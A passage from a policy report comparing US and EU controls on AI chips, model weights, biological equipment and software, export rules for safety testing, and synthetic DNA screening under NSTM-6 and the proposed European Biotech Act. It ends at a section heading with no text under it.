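- The Chinese buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.

These conditions protect American supply at least as much as they restrict what China can do. Oddly, a Chinese company might get approval for H200s at a data centre in China, but the department still presumes refusal if the company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country. President Trump had said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. Calcara and Meyers conclude that national security, industrial policy and commercial dealmaking now compete within US export policy. They report that European leaders worry a deal between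 Washington and Beijing could change any part of that policy.

The November rule is mainly meant to stop restricted companies from renting advanced chips they cannot buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), which equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. Computing that only ranks or recommends products and content is exempt.

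This limit is tight for the largest models. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for weights, but in three months they could perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the amount used to train Evo 2. The rule can therefore hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a leading general-purpose model on rented chips, but it doesn't prevent it from training substantial biological models. Running a downloaded model requires far fewer chips than training either kind.

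European data centres have to comply too. If one in Finland wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary, its supplier would need a US licence. The supplier must also ask how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips but should review who owns their customers.

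The rule might affect distillation in some cases. Holland & Knight explain that it also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A European developer that serves its model from rented chips might therefore fall under the rule if Chinese companies used the model heavily enough. The department will have to clarify how this applies to ordinary subscriptions. A company that collected a model's answers through many small accounts would probably still go undetected.

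The rule may not last in this form. The department had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite both the old advice and the bill. The department is also taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule.

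The department also now maintains that an older control always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or was the main remote user. It has told companies that interpreted the control more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and European operators with large Chinese customers would benefit if the firm is right.

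Members of Congress are pressing for stricter controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step in closing loopholes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records on a Singapore investigation into diverted chips that involves Nvidia, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

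### Europe's lithography machines

The EU designs few advanced AI chips, and under the 2025 EU-US trade framework it plans to buy large quantities from American companies. But chipmakers everywhere depend on equipment from the Dutch company ASML, which leads the market in lithography machines. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that manufacturers need to produce the most advanced chips efficiently.

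The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China. In September 2023 it also began to require licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to older types. It used national measures, which EU law permits. The US government had pressed for restrictions despite ASML's opposition. According to Calcara and Meyers, American officials then feared that China would build its own lithography industry, so they urged European governments to control components as well. Such controls would affect the German companies Zeiss, which makes the optics, and Trumpf, which makes lasers, as well as the chemical producer BASF.

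These machines give Europe leverage. If the Netherlands licensed exports of its best machines to China, Chinese factories could in time produce many of the chips that the United States refuses to sell. American decisions can also weaken the Dutch controls. When the United States lets Nvidia sell H200s to China, Chinese developers get computing power that their own factories would struggle to provide, while ASML still forgoes its sales. Each side therefore has a reason to want a say in the other's licensing, but no arrangement gives them one. The Netherlands has hesitated to join Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, partly because it sidelines the EU.

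Europe's position also exposes it to pressure from both the United States and China. ASML's machines contain American technology, so the United States can legally restrict their sale if the Dutch government will not. China can retaliate against Europe even for American decisions. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by a blacklisted firm. China responded with limits on rare earth exports that also affected European manufacturers. Both countries suspended their measures after President Trump met President Xi in October. The EU was not involved in the American decision or in the talks that eased the dispute.

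The Commission also cannot use the machines as leverage in negotiations, because the Dutch and German governments issue the licences. Member states also disagree about how far to treat China as a threat. Calcara and Meyers argue that more unity would help Europe turn its strengths into influence. This is plausible, but more unity would require the Netherlands and Germany to share control over some of their most valuable companies.

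Critics argue that such controls defeat their own purpose by pushing China towards self-sufficiency, after which the West has nothing left to withhold. They cite the phone that the Chinese company Huawei released in 2023 with a seven-nanometre chip, which a Chinese factory had made without ASML's most advanced machines. They also cite Beijing's 2025 instruction to large technology firms to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US limits. Supporters can reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway, and that making a phone chip is far easier than supplying large data centres. Both sides may be right, since a control can slow a rival for some years while giving it a stronger reason to catch up. The effect on biological misuse is remote, because withholding a chipmaking machine today reduces the supply of chips only years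 later and does not affect models that already exist.

### If a developer publishes the weights

A California company that trained a general-purpose model able to give expert help with virology could publish the weights without an export licence. Even the diffusion rule's security requirements did not prevent intentional publication. CAISI could test the model beforehand if the company agreed, but it could not order the company to delay publication.

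A company in Paris would not need an export licence either, but it would have duties under the EU AI Act. The act classes the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. The AI Office can require changes to a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

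The Californian company would have the same duties if it offered its model in the EU. European law therefore has some influence over both releases while the developer is still deciding whether to publish, and almost none afterwards. The AI Office could make the company take down its own copy, but people in other countries would already have downloaded theirs. The company could also try to avoid the act by excluding European users in its terms, though copies would soon reach Europe anyway.

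Even the European duties would probably not apply to a biological model like Evo 2, because the act's rules are for general-purpose models. Governments could add closed biological models to their export control lists, but a developer could still remove a model from control by publishing it. The developer, its funders and perhaps its university would decide whether to publish.

Publishing a model's weights lets small laboratories adapt it to their own data, allows outsiders to study its flaws and makes European researchers less dependent on American companies. The argument against publishing is that nobody can reverse a release. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add safeguards within hours. The developer of an open model has to assess the risks correctly before release, including the risk of later retraining like that done on Evo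 2. Testing before release is therefore much more important for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### How much time controls can buy

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This suggests a limit on what protecting weights can achieve, because even if a developer guarded its newest model perfectly, others could expect to download one of similar general ability about four months later. The diffusion rule would have had the same limit, since its threshold rose with the best published model.

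Chip controls could provide more time by slowing developers who publish their models' weights. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release some of the strongest open-weight models, and they might fall further behind if they had fewer chips. The estimate cannot show how large this effect is, because it reflects conditions with chip controls already in place, and nobody can observe how short the lag would be without them. The lag could also grow with no change in the law if a few leading companies decided to stop publishing their weights.

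The value of a four-month lead depends on the danger. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival benefits for as long as the lead lasts. Misuse depends on whether a model is good enough for a particular harmful task. Once such a model is public, an attacker can use it indefinitely, even if closed models have since improved. Delay therefore helps only if someone uses the time. In four months, officials could test the closed model, warn DNA suppliers and begin to correct weaknesses in the suppliers' screening, but they could rarely pass a law or stockpile vaccines.

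Epoch's four-month estimate concerns general ability across many tests, and two models with similar averages can differ greatly in virology, especially if one developer removed data on dangerous viruses. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic placed above its CB-1 threshold, dates from the spring of 2026. Adding four months would mean that an open-weight model with the same general ability appeared in the second half of the year, but not necessarily one with the same ability in biology.

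The delay for an attacker could also be shorter than four months, because a somewhat weaker open model that answers every question may be more useful than a closed model that refuses to answer the important ones.

RAND's survey found that the developers of many biological AI models publish them from the start, so there is no lag before open release and no closed version for a licence to protect.

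## Export controls on pathogens, laboratory equipment and biological software

Governments have for decades required licenses to export the pathogens and laboratory equipment that someone would need to make what a biological AI model has designed. The United States and the EU agree more closely on these controls than on those for AI chips, because both take most of their biological controls from the Australia Group's lists.

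### From an informal agreement to binding law

The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that agree on common export control lists for chemical and biological items. It has grown from fifteen members in 1985 to 42 countries and the EU (Australia Group, 2025). Its members include every EU member state, the United States, Japan and India, but not China or Russia.

The Australia Group is not based on a treaty. Its members adopt each change to the control lists by consensus and then write it into their own law. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, the group expects members to refuse a licence if a listed item might be used in a chemical or biological weapons programme. If one member has refused a sale, others consult it before approving essentially the same sale. But each government judges the risk for itself, and after the June 2026 meeting in Paris the Australia Group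 (2026) repeated that members keep sovereign control over licensing and enforcement.

The DNA synthesizer illustrates how an entry becomes law. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers automated machines designed to make continuous strands longer than 0.5 kilobases (500 letters of genetic sequence). It also covers software designed for these machines if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. According to the Federal Register, members agreed on the software control at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and then adopted it by a silence procedure. Under this procedure, a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline.

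In October 2021, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the software to the Commerce Control List, its list of dual-use items. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation* sets out which destinations need a licence, mostly countries outside the Australia Group. An American company therefore needs a licence to send the software to China but not to Germany.

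In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 makes the controls binding. The Commission updates the common list, in Annex I of the regulation, about once a year. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have two months to object to an update and can extend that by two more, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The EU and US lists both put synthesizers under number 2B352, but the licensing differs. EU law requires authorisation to export listed items anywhere outside the EU, although a general authorisation covers most equipment going to the United States and a few other close partners.

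The US and EU do not always update their control lists at the same time. In July 2022 the Australia Group agreed to control four marine toxins. BIS (2023) published the US control in January 2023. The Commission adopted an update covering marine toxins on 23 February, Agence Europe reported, but it could not take effect until the Parliament and the Council had had a chance to object. The EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026 included decisions the group had made in 2025. A year's delay matters more for software than for fermenters, which change slowly.

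### Goods that are not on the list

A buyer can try to avoid a control by ordering equipment just below the size limit. The Australia Group's list includes fermenters, the vessels in which laboratories grow microbes or cells, only if they hold at least 20 litres. The group's experts suggest that governments warn companies about smaller fermenters, especially when a customer orders several.

Article 4 of the EU regulation, a catch-all clause, requires a licence to export an unlisted item if the authorities have told the exporter that it may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that could deliver them. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

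Member states may require a licence when an exporter only suspects that its goods are meant for weapons, although the common EU rule does not. The Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia both do so, according to a European Commission notice (2026). If a trading company ordered ten 15-litre fermenters and refused to name the laboratory that wanted them, a manufacturer in Flanders would probably have to apply for a licence. A manufacturer in a member state without the stricter rule could legally ship them without one, unless it knew of a weapons purpose or the authorities had warned it.

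Member states can also adopt their own control lists under Article 9, as the Netherlands did for lithography machines. The Commission published a compilation of these national lists in July 2026. Publication allows other member states to require a licence for the same items under Article 10, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. They don't have to, so if Spain controlled a laboratory instrument and Portugal did not, a buyer could turn to a Portuguese supplier. National lists let a government act without waiting for 42 countries to agree, but they also make controls less uniform across the EU.

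In the United States, by contrast, the same federal rules apply wherever a company is based. American law has catch-all controls too, some of which apply to people as well as goods. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that Americans anywhere in the world need authorisation for any service that they know may assist or benefit the development of biological weapons.

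### The American controls of January 2025

The United States identified synthesizer software as a possible emerging technology before the Australia Group acted, but listed it only after the group had agreed to control it. BIS said that a multilateral control gave American companies a level playing field. In January 2025, BIS unilaterally imposed controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument.

The rule (Federal Register, 2025) covers advanced flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure many features of individual cells, if they are specially designed for spectral analysis or have at least 26 detectors or channels. It also covers liquid chromatography mass spectrometers specially designed for top-down proteomics, the study of whole proteins rather than fragments. Instruments that American regulators have cleared as medical devices are exempt.

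BIS was worried that a rival country could train AI on the large, detailed biological datasets that both kinds of instrument produce. Neither kind makes pathogens. The military applications that BIS listed include human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new materials and "possibly biological weapons". The rule is therefore mainly about proliferation to states rather than lone attackers, who would have little use for either machine.

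Under the rule, exporters need no licence for exports to a group of mostly allied countries, including most EU members. For China, Russia and certain other countries, BIS applies a presumption of refusal. BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licences a year. The Biden administration issued the rule four days before leaving office, but it appeared to escape President Trump's freeze on new regulations, according to WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025). The White House approved a final version in December 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025). The final version's title mentions software as well as equipment and technology, but BIS does not appear to have published it.

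The EU does not appear to have followed the US. Neither instrument is on the Australia Group's October 2025 list, so the Commission had no decision from the group to adopt. The Commission's 2025 update added peptide synthesizers, which the group controls, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. But AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists no biological instruments among the new items for November 2026. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy an American cytometer might therefore buy a comparable European one, unless the European one contains enough American technology to need a US licence.

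The United States could ask its partners to adopt the same control, but it is not obvious which forum it should use. The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons, and most of the uses that worried BIS are military but neither chemical nor biological. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, would be a more natural choice, but Russia is a member and has reportedly blocked controls on other emerging technologies there. Acting alone was faster than seeking agreement, but the control will be weaker as long as buyers have other suppliers.

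### Biological AI models

Neither the EU nor the US control list mentions the weights of biological AI models. The control on synthesizer software applies only to software designed for the listed machines, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Imposes New Export Restrictions on Software for Biological Equipment* (2021). It probably does not cover Evo 2, because users can send the sequences the model produces to any DNA synthesis company. The only US entry for model weights covered large general-purpose models, and the Commerce Department removed it in November 2026.

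Model weights also fit poorly into the existing legal categories. The Australia Group defines software as one or more programs, which are sequences of instructions for a computer, but weights are numbers that a program uses. The group defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and it is hard to identify a listed product that requires a general protein-design model. A model's answer can still be technology in this sense if it explains how to produce a listed pathogen, so export law can restrict the answer without restricting the model.

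Even if the US and EU added biological models to their export control lists, models that developers had released openly would still be exempt as public information. The Australia Group and the EU exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that people can obtain it and are free to pass it on.

In the ESM3 family of protein-design models, for example, anyone can download the smallest version, but users can reach the two larger ones only through the developer's server, which has safety filters (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*). A new control-list entry could require an export licence for the larger models' weights, but the smallest model would probably be exempt because it is already public. Lawyers might dispute that exemption if the model's licence terms limited who could pass it on, though restrictions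 that come only from copyright do not count.

US and EU exemptions for research differ more. American law excludes fundamental research, which broadly means research that scientists intend and are free to publish. The Australia Group and the EU exempt "basic scientific research", which must aim mainly at new knowledge rather than a practical goal. This exemption covers technology but not software.

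Suppose a university team trains a model to design antibiotics and wants to send the weights to a colleague in Brazil before publishing them. If the US and EU both controlled such weights, an American team could claim a research exemption because it plans to publish. A Dutch team would have a weaker claim, because designing antibiotics is a practical goal.

A control with these exemptions would perversely restrict developers that keep their weights private but not those that publish them. Without the exemptions, though, scientists would need a government licence to publish some of their work, which many would see as censorship. The catch-all clause could stop a European company from sending a closed model to a suspected weapons laboratory. But it does not solve the problem of published weights, because it depends on information about an intended use, and a developer that posts its weights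 online usually has no particular user in mind.

The Commission also could not add biological models to the common list on its own initiative, because amendments must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted, usually in one of the international groups. After the deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement, EU members accepted some commitments outside its consensus decisions, and the Commission used these to add advanced chips and quantum computers to the list in 2025. Member states might be able to accept similar commitments on biological models if the Australia Group could not agree, but the Commission would need them from all 27.

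No such proposal appears close to adoption. Australia Group members discussed AI in June 2026, but in their published statement they said only that it has benefits and risks. The Centre for Future Generations and its partners have asked the EU to support international coordination on access to the most advanced biological design tools. They also want people with access to these tools to undergo a thorough review before deploying them internationally.

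### When a conversation counts as an export

Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident.

Suppose an American company invites a German virologist to San Francisco to test an unreleased model. She asks how to produce a dangerous virus, and the model's answer includes details that are not public. If the virus is on the Commerce Control List, the company may have exported controlled technology to Germany, and training the model only on public data might not be a defense. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a model can combine public facts into something new, and a company's confidential test results generally do not count as published.

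Whether the company needs a licence depends on what information the model's output contains and which of two sets of rules applies. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use technology, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military use.

| What the model reveals | German expert | Expert from outside the Australia Group |
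|---|---|---|
| Published information | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished technology for producing a listed pathogen | Usually no licence | Usually a Commerce Department licence |
| Technical data on an agent modified for military use | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation |

The main difficulty for a European expert is therefore the military rules. They have exemptions for a few close allies, but these exclude information about biological agents and do not cover Germany. The company cannot know beforehand whether an answer will contain military information, because the test is meant to find out what the model can reveal. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to get authorisation before the virologist starts.

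Bloomfield and colleagues say this can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay its product, use only American testers or risk heavy penalties. Excluding foreigners could make the tests worse, since many of the leading experts come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the EU. American testers who get a model to describe steps towards a weapon might worry that they have assisted weapons development. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not count as assistance, but they want BIS to say so explicitly.

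In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation. This is evidence that the rules trouble at least one large developer, though OpenAI would also benefit from looser rules. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no case of a company cancelling a test or the government punishing a tester. But a company that left a foreign expert off its team would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of known cases does not show that the rules have little effect on testing.

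Some remedies would need no new exemption, because both departments can already issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people. Bloomfield and colleagues want guidance on how developers can use these for safety tests, as well as guaranteed response times. They also propose a narrow exemption under each set of rules. It would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries without applying each time, if they screened their staff, kept records for the government and accepted audits. These conditions matter because the exemption would cover the most dangerous answers a model can give.

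The same paper would not exempt developers from export law altogether. If a released model gave controlled information to foreign users, its developer could be responsible for a deemed export, which gives companies a reason to test their models carefully before release.

EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule. A French company could normally show the same answer to an American visitor in Paris without a licence, unless it knew, or the authorities had warned it, that she intended to use the answer for weapons. Emailing the answer to her office in Washington could count as exporting technology under the EU regulation. An American exemption would make it easier for Europeans to test models in San Francisco but would not change the rules for sending results from Paris.

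## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Export controls apply to synthetic DNA and synthesizers only when they cross a border. But scientists usually order DNA online, often from a company in the same country, and no licensing office sees the order. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks both the sequence and the customer before filling the order.

DNA suppliers first screened orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software that DNA companies could use. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its first comprehensive guidance in 2010, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, but suppliers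 did not have to follow it.

### The sequence and the customer

A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to the danger of a pathogen or toxin. Suppliers' software looks for these sequences by comparing each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when the software finds a match, DNA companies like his own investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the molecule.

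Screening only sequences or only customers is not much use. Vaccine developers have good reason to order parts of dangerous viruses, so a supplier that refused every match would halt valuable research. A supplier that checked only its customers would miss a trusted scientist who ordered something they should not have. HHS therefore recommends that suppliers verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern and that all parties keep records of any transfers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, its preparedness office.

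Companies and officials have long disagreed about how to match sequences. The "best match" method in the 2010 guidance considered only the known sequence closest to the order. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, instead had a person read the complete list of similar sequences. Best match is cheaper and gives every company the same answer, but it can miss a danger that appears second on the list. HHS acknowledged this criticism but replied that it would be difficult to develop clear and consistent criteria for sending an order to a human reviewer.

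The Biden administration's 2024 framework still relied on best matches. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers had to check each 200-letter window of an order against the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates. A window was a sequence of concern if its best match was one of these, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. This exception matters because related organisms share genes. For example, much of the anthrax bacterium's DNA is nearly identical to that of a related bacterium that farmers spray on crops to kill insects.

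Screeners can judge a DNA sequence by whether it would help something infect or poison people, rather than by whether it comes from an organism on a list. In principle, this catches more real dangers, because very different sequences can have the same function. Two enzymes may break down the same sugar, for example, although their sequences have little in common. It also raises fewer false alarms, because many of a deadly microbe's genes are harmless. But judging function is much harder than checking a list, because scientists do not know what many genes do, and two competent reviewers could disagree about the same order.

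The US government had planned to switch from screening DNA sequences by their resemblance to known threats to screening them by function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials still had not issued the promised guidance on applying the new standard. AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening software, and screening companies have issued patches, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

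### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. It applies to everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, including subrecipients, who get part of another institution's grant. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that they will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified companies, called "Adherent Suppliers".

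To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of sequence) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

A reseller and a manufacturer can meet these requirements jointly, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. HHS will publish the list of qualifying suppliers, in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

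The biggest change is that NIST will now check compliance, which suppliers mostly attested to themselves under the 2024 framework. NIST will set the standards, verify screeners, and test both screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. That algorithm will determine how far the new system judges sequences by their function rather than their resemblance to known ones.

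The threshold of 50 nucleotides is much shorter than most genes. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, from the non-profit biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that scientists can now assemble genomes from short pieces, so screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. But shorter sequences contain less information, so they are more likely to resemble dangerous ones by coincidence.

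Benchtop synthesizers need a different arrangement because their owners can make DNA without placing an order. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines, so a laboratory that had bought one legitimately could have printed any sequence, as could a new employee or someone who later stole the machine. NSTM-6 also covers their use and requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Owners may do limited work offline, under conditions that NIST has verified.

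Screeners must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will standardise the deadlines. Because the screener also reports, a supplier cannot conceal a flagged order to protect a good customer.

A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, so a university that falsely claimed to follow the rules could be sued. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong incentive to control purchasing centrally and prevent orders from unlisted suppliers.

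The policy takes effect in phases and will be in full force in October 2027. By then NIST must have written the standards and verified enough screeners to handle every covered order, yet its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". A future president can also revise the policy.

### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. A supplier that serves both universities and private firms may find it simpler to screen everyone. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can offer lower prices and faster delivery than competitors that screen.

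The policy covers federally funded buyers, whom the government already knows best, but a would-be attacker is unlikely to seek federal funding. It protects against other buyers only if suppliers voluntarily extend their screening to them. It still has some value against insiders at funded laboratories. It will also create a market for verified screeners, which a later law could require all suppliers to use.

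Two bipartisan bills before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would go further. The main Senate proposal, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require DNA providers to screen orders and customers and direct federal agencies to set up a national framework, according to Gammack. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsor it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a House bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan as narrower.

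NTI wants Congress to combine the strengths of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 in one law. The law would cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST's tests of screeners would include AI-designed sequences. NTI hopes the law will pass early in the Congress that begins in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills.

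California's legislature has considered its own bill, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack welcomes the effort but argues that rules that differ from state to state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. The same objection applies to differing national rules within the EU, where a buyer can order from any member state without a customs check.

An open letter on 3 June 2026 called on Congress to pass mandatory screening and record-keeping rules in its current session. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed it, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and David Baker, who won a Nobel prize for protein design. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur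 virologists* reports that they want the same rules for all manufacturers, with records that would let investigators trace an order.

Supporting DNA screening is in AI companies' interest because, according to ChinaTalk, the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and costs AI developers little. An AI company's chief executive gives up nothing by supporting it, whereas limits on releasing models would affect his own business. This self-interest is a reason to doubt that screening should replace safeguards on models, but it does not make screening less useful. Many DNA suppliers also support a mandate, even though they would bear the cost.

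### The European proposal

No EU law yet requires suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed regulation that mainly promotes health biotechnology, would require this in Chapter VIII. The Commission argues that national rules on screening differ or do not exist, which raises companies' costs and puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage.

Chapter VIII covers the "biotechnology products of concern" listed in an annex to the regulation. Only people with a legitimate need could obtain or use them. The Commission could add products or change thresholds by a delegated act, which is much quicker than amending the law.

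For each sale of a listed product, the supplier would have to verify the customer's identity, record the transaction and assess the customer's need. It would ask for the customer's affiliation, documents showing that the institution is genuine, and the intended use. It would also consider whether the customer had relevant publications and suitable facilities. The supplier could reuse a check of the same customer from the past five years if the new order was not significantly different.

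The proposal's unusually detailed warning signs include a customer with no connection to the life sciences, a request for misleading labels, cash payment for an expensive order and delivery to a home address. Suppliers and online marketplaces would have to keep records for three years, refuse suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours to a national contact point connected to the police. Similar duties would apply to people not in business, so a professor who gave a listed product to a friend at another university would need to make the same checks.

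Manufacturers could sell benchtop synthesizers in the EU only if the machines contained a mechanism to screen for sequences of concern. A machine that stored the database of these sequences would have to encrypt it and prevent users from extracting it, because otherwise any customer could obtain a list of dangerous sequences.

Chapter VIII gives much less detail on how a supplier should examine an order's sequence. The supplier would have to check the sequence somehow to know whether a product is on the list, but the chapter does not require screening software to be certified or tested by a government. The Commission could issue guidance on what counts as a sequence of concern, and national authorities would audit suppliers, mainly on how they assess need and detect suspicious orders. A supplier with poor screening software might therefore still do well in an audit if its customer forms were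 excellent.

Each member state would appoint an inspection authority that could demand records, visit premises and make test purchases. It could also fine a supplier up to 5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. The Commission could support and monitor these authorities but would not inspect suppliers itself. As with export licences, enforcement could therefore be stricter in some countries than in others.

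The proposal would also create an advisory group of up to 25 experts on biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI, who would advise on updates to the product list and monitor AI models used in biology. If they suspected that a model outside the EU AI Act posed a "biological systemic risk", they would alert the Commission and the member states, which would have to take appropriate measures. This could partly close the gap around models like Evo 2. But an alert would not itself give anyone the power to withdraw a model, and it would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

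Chapter VIII of the Commission's draft regulation will not bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the same text, and they could still change or remove the chapter in negotiations. The Commission has also proposed an accompanying directive, but a vote on that separate law would not adopt Chapter VIII.

### How the two systems compare

| | United States, NSTM-6 | European Union, Chapter VIII as proposed |
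|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Executive policy; full force in October 2027 | Regulation that Parliament and Council must still adopt |
| Who has duties | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Anyone who supplies a listed product in the EU, whoever funds the buyer |
| Orders covered | All orders of 50 or more nucleotides | Products of concern in an annex, with thresholds the Commission can change |
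| Sequence check | By a screener that NIST has verified | No certified method; the Commission may issue guidance |
| Customer check | Supplier verifies the customer | Supplier verifies identity and assesses legitimate need; a similar check is valid for five years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Machine refuses jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use | Machine contains a screening mechanism and protects its database |
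| Reports | To federal authorities such as the FBI; NIST will standardise deadlines | To a national contact point within 24 hours |
| Records | At least eight years | Three years |
| Oversight | NIST tests screeners and suppliers | National authorities audit suppliers and make test purchases |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and possible fraud claims | Fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide turnover |

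The American policy, NSTM-6, has a better technical check than the European proposal but a narrower reach. It does not apply when a privately funded company in Boston orders DNA from a supplier that does not screen. The European rules would apply to a similar company in Lyon if it ordered a listed product, but the supplier might use screening software that no government has tested.

### One order under both sets of rules

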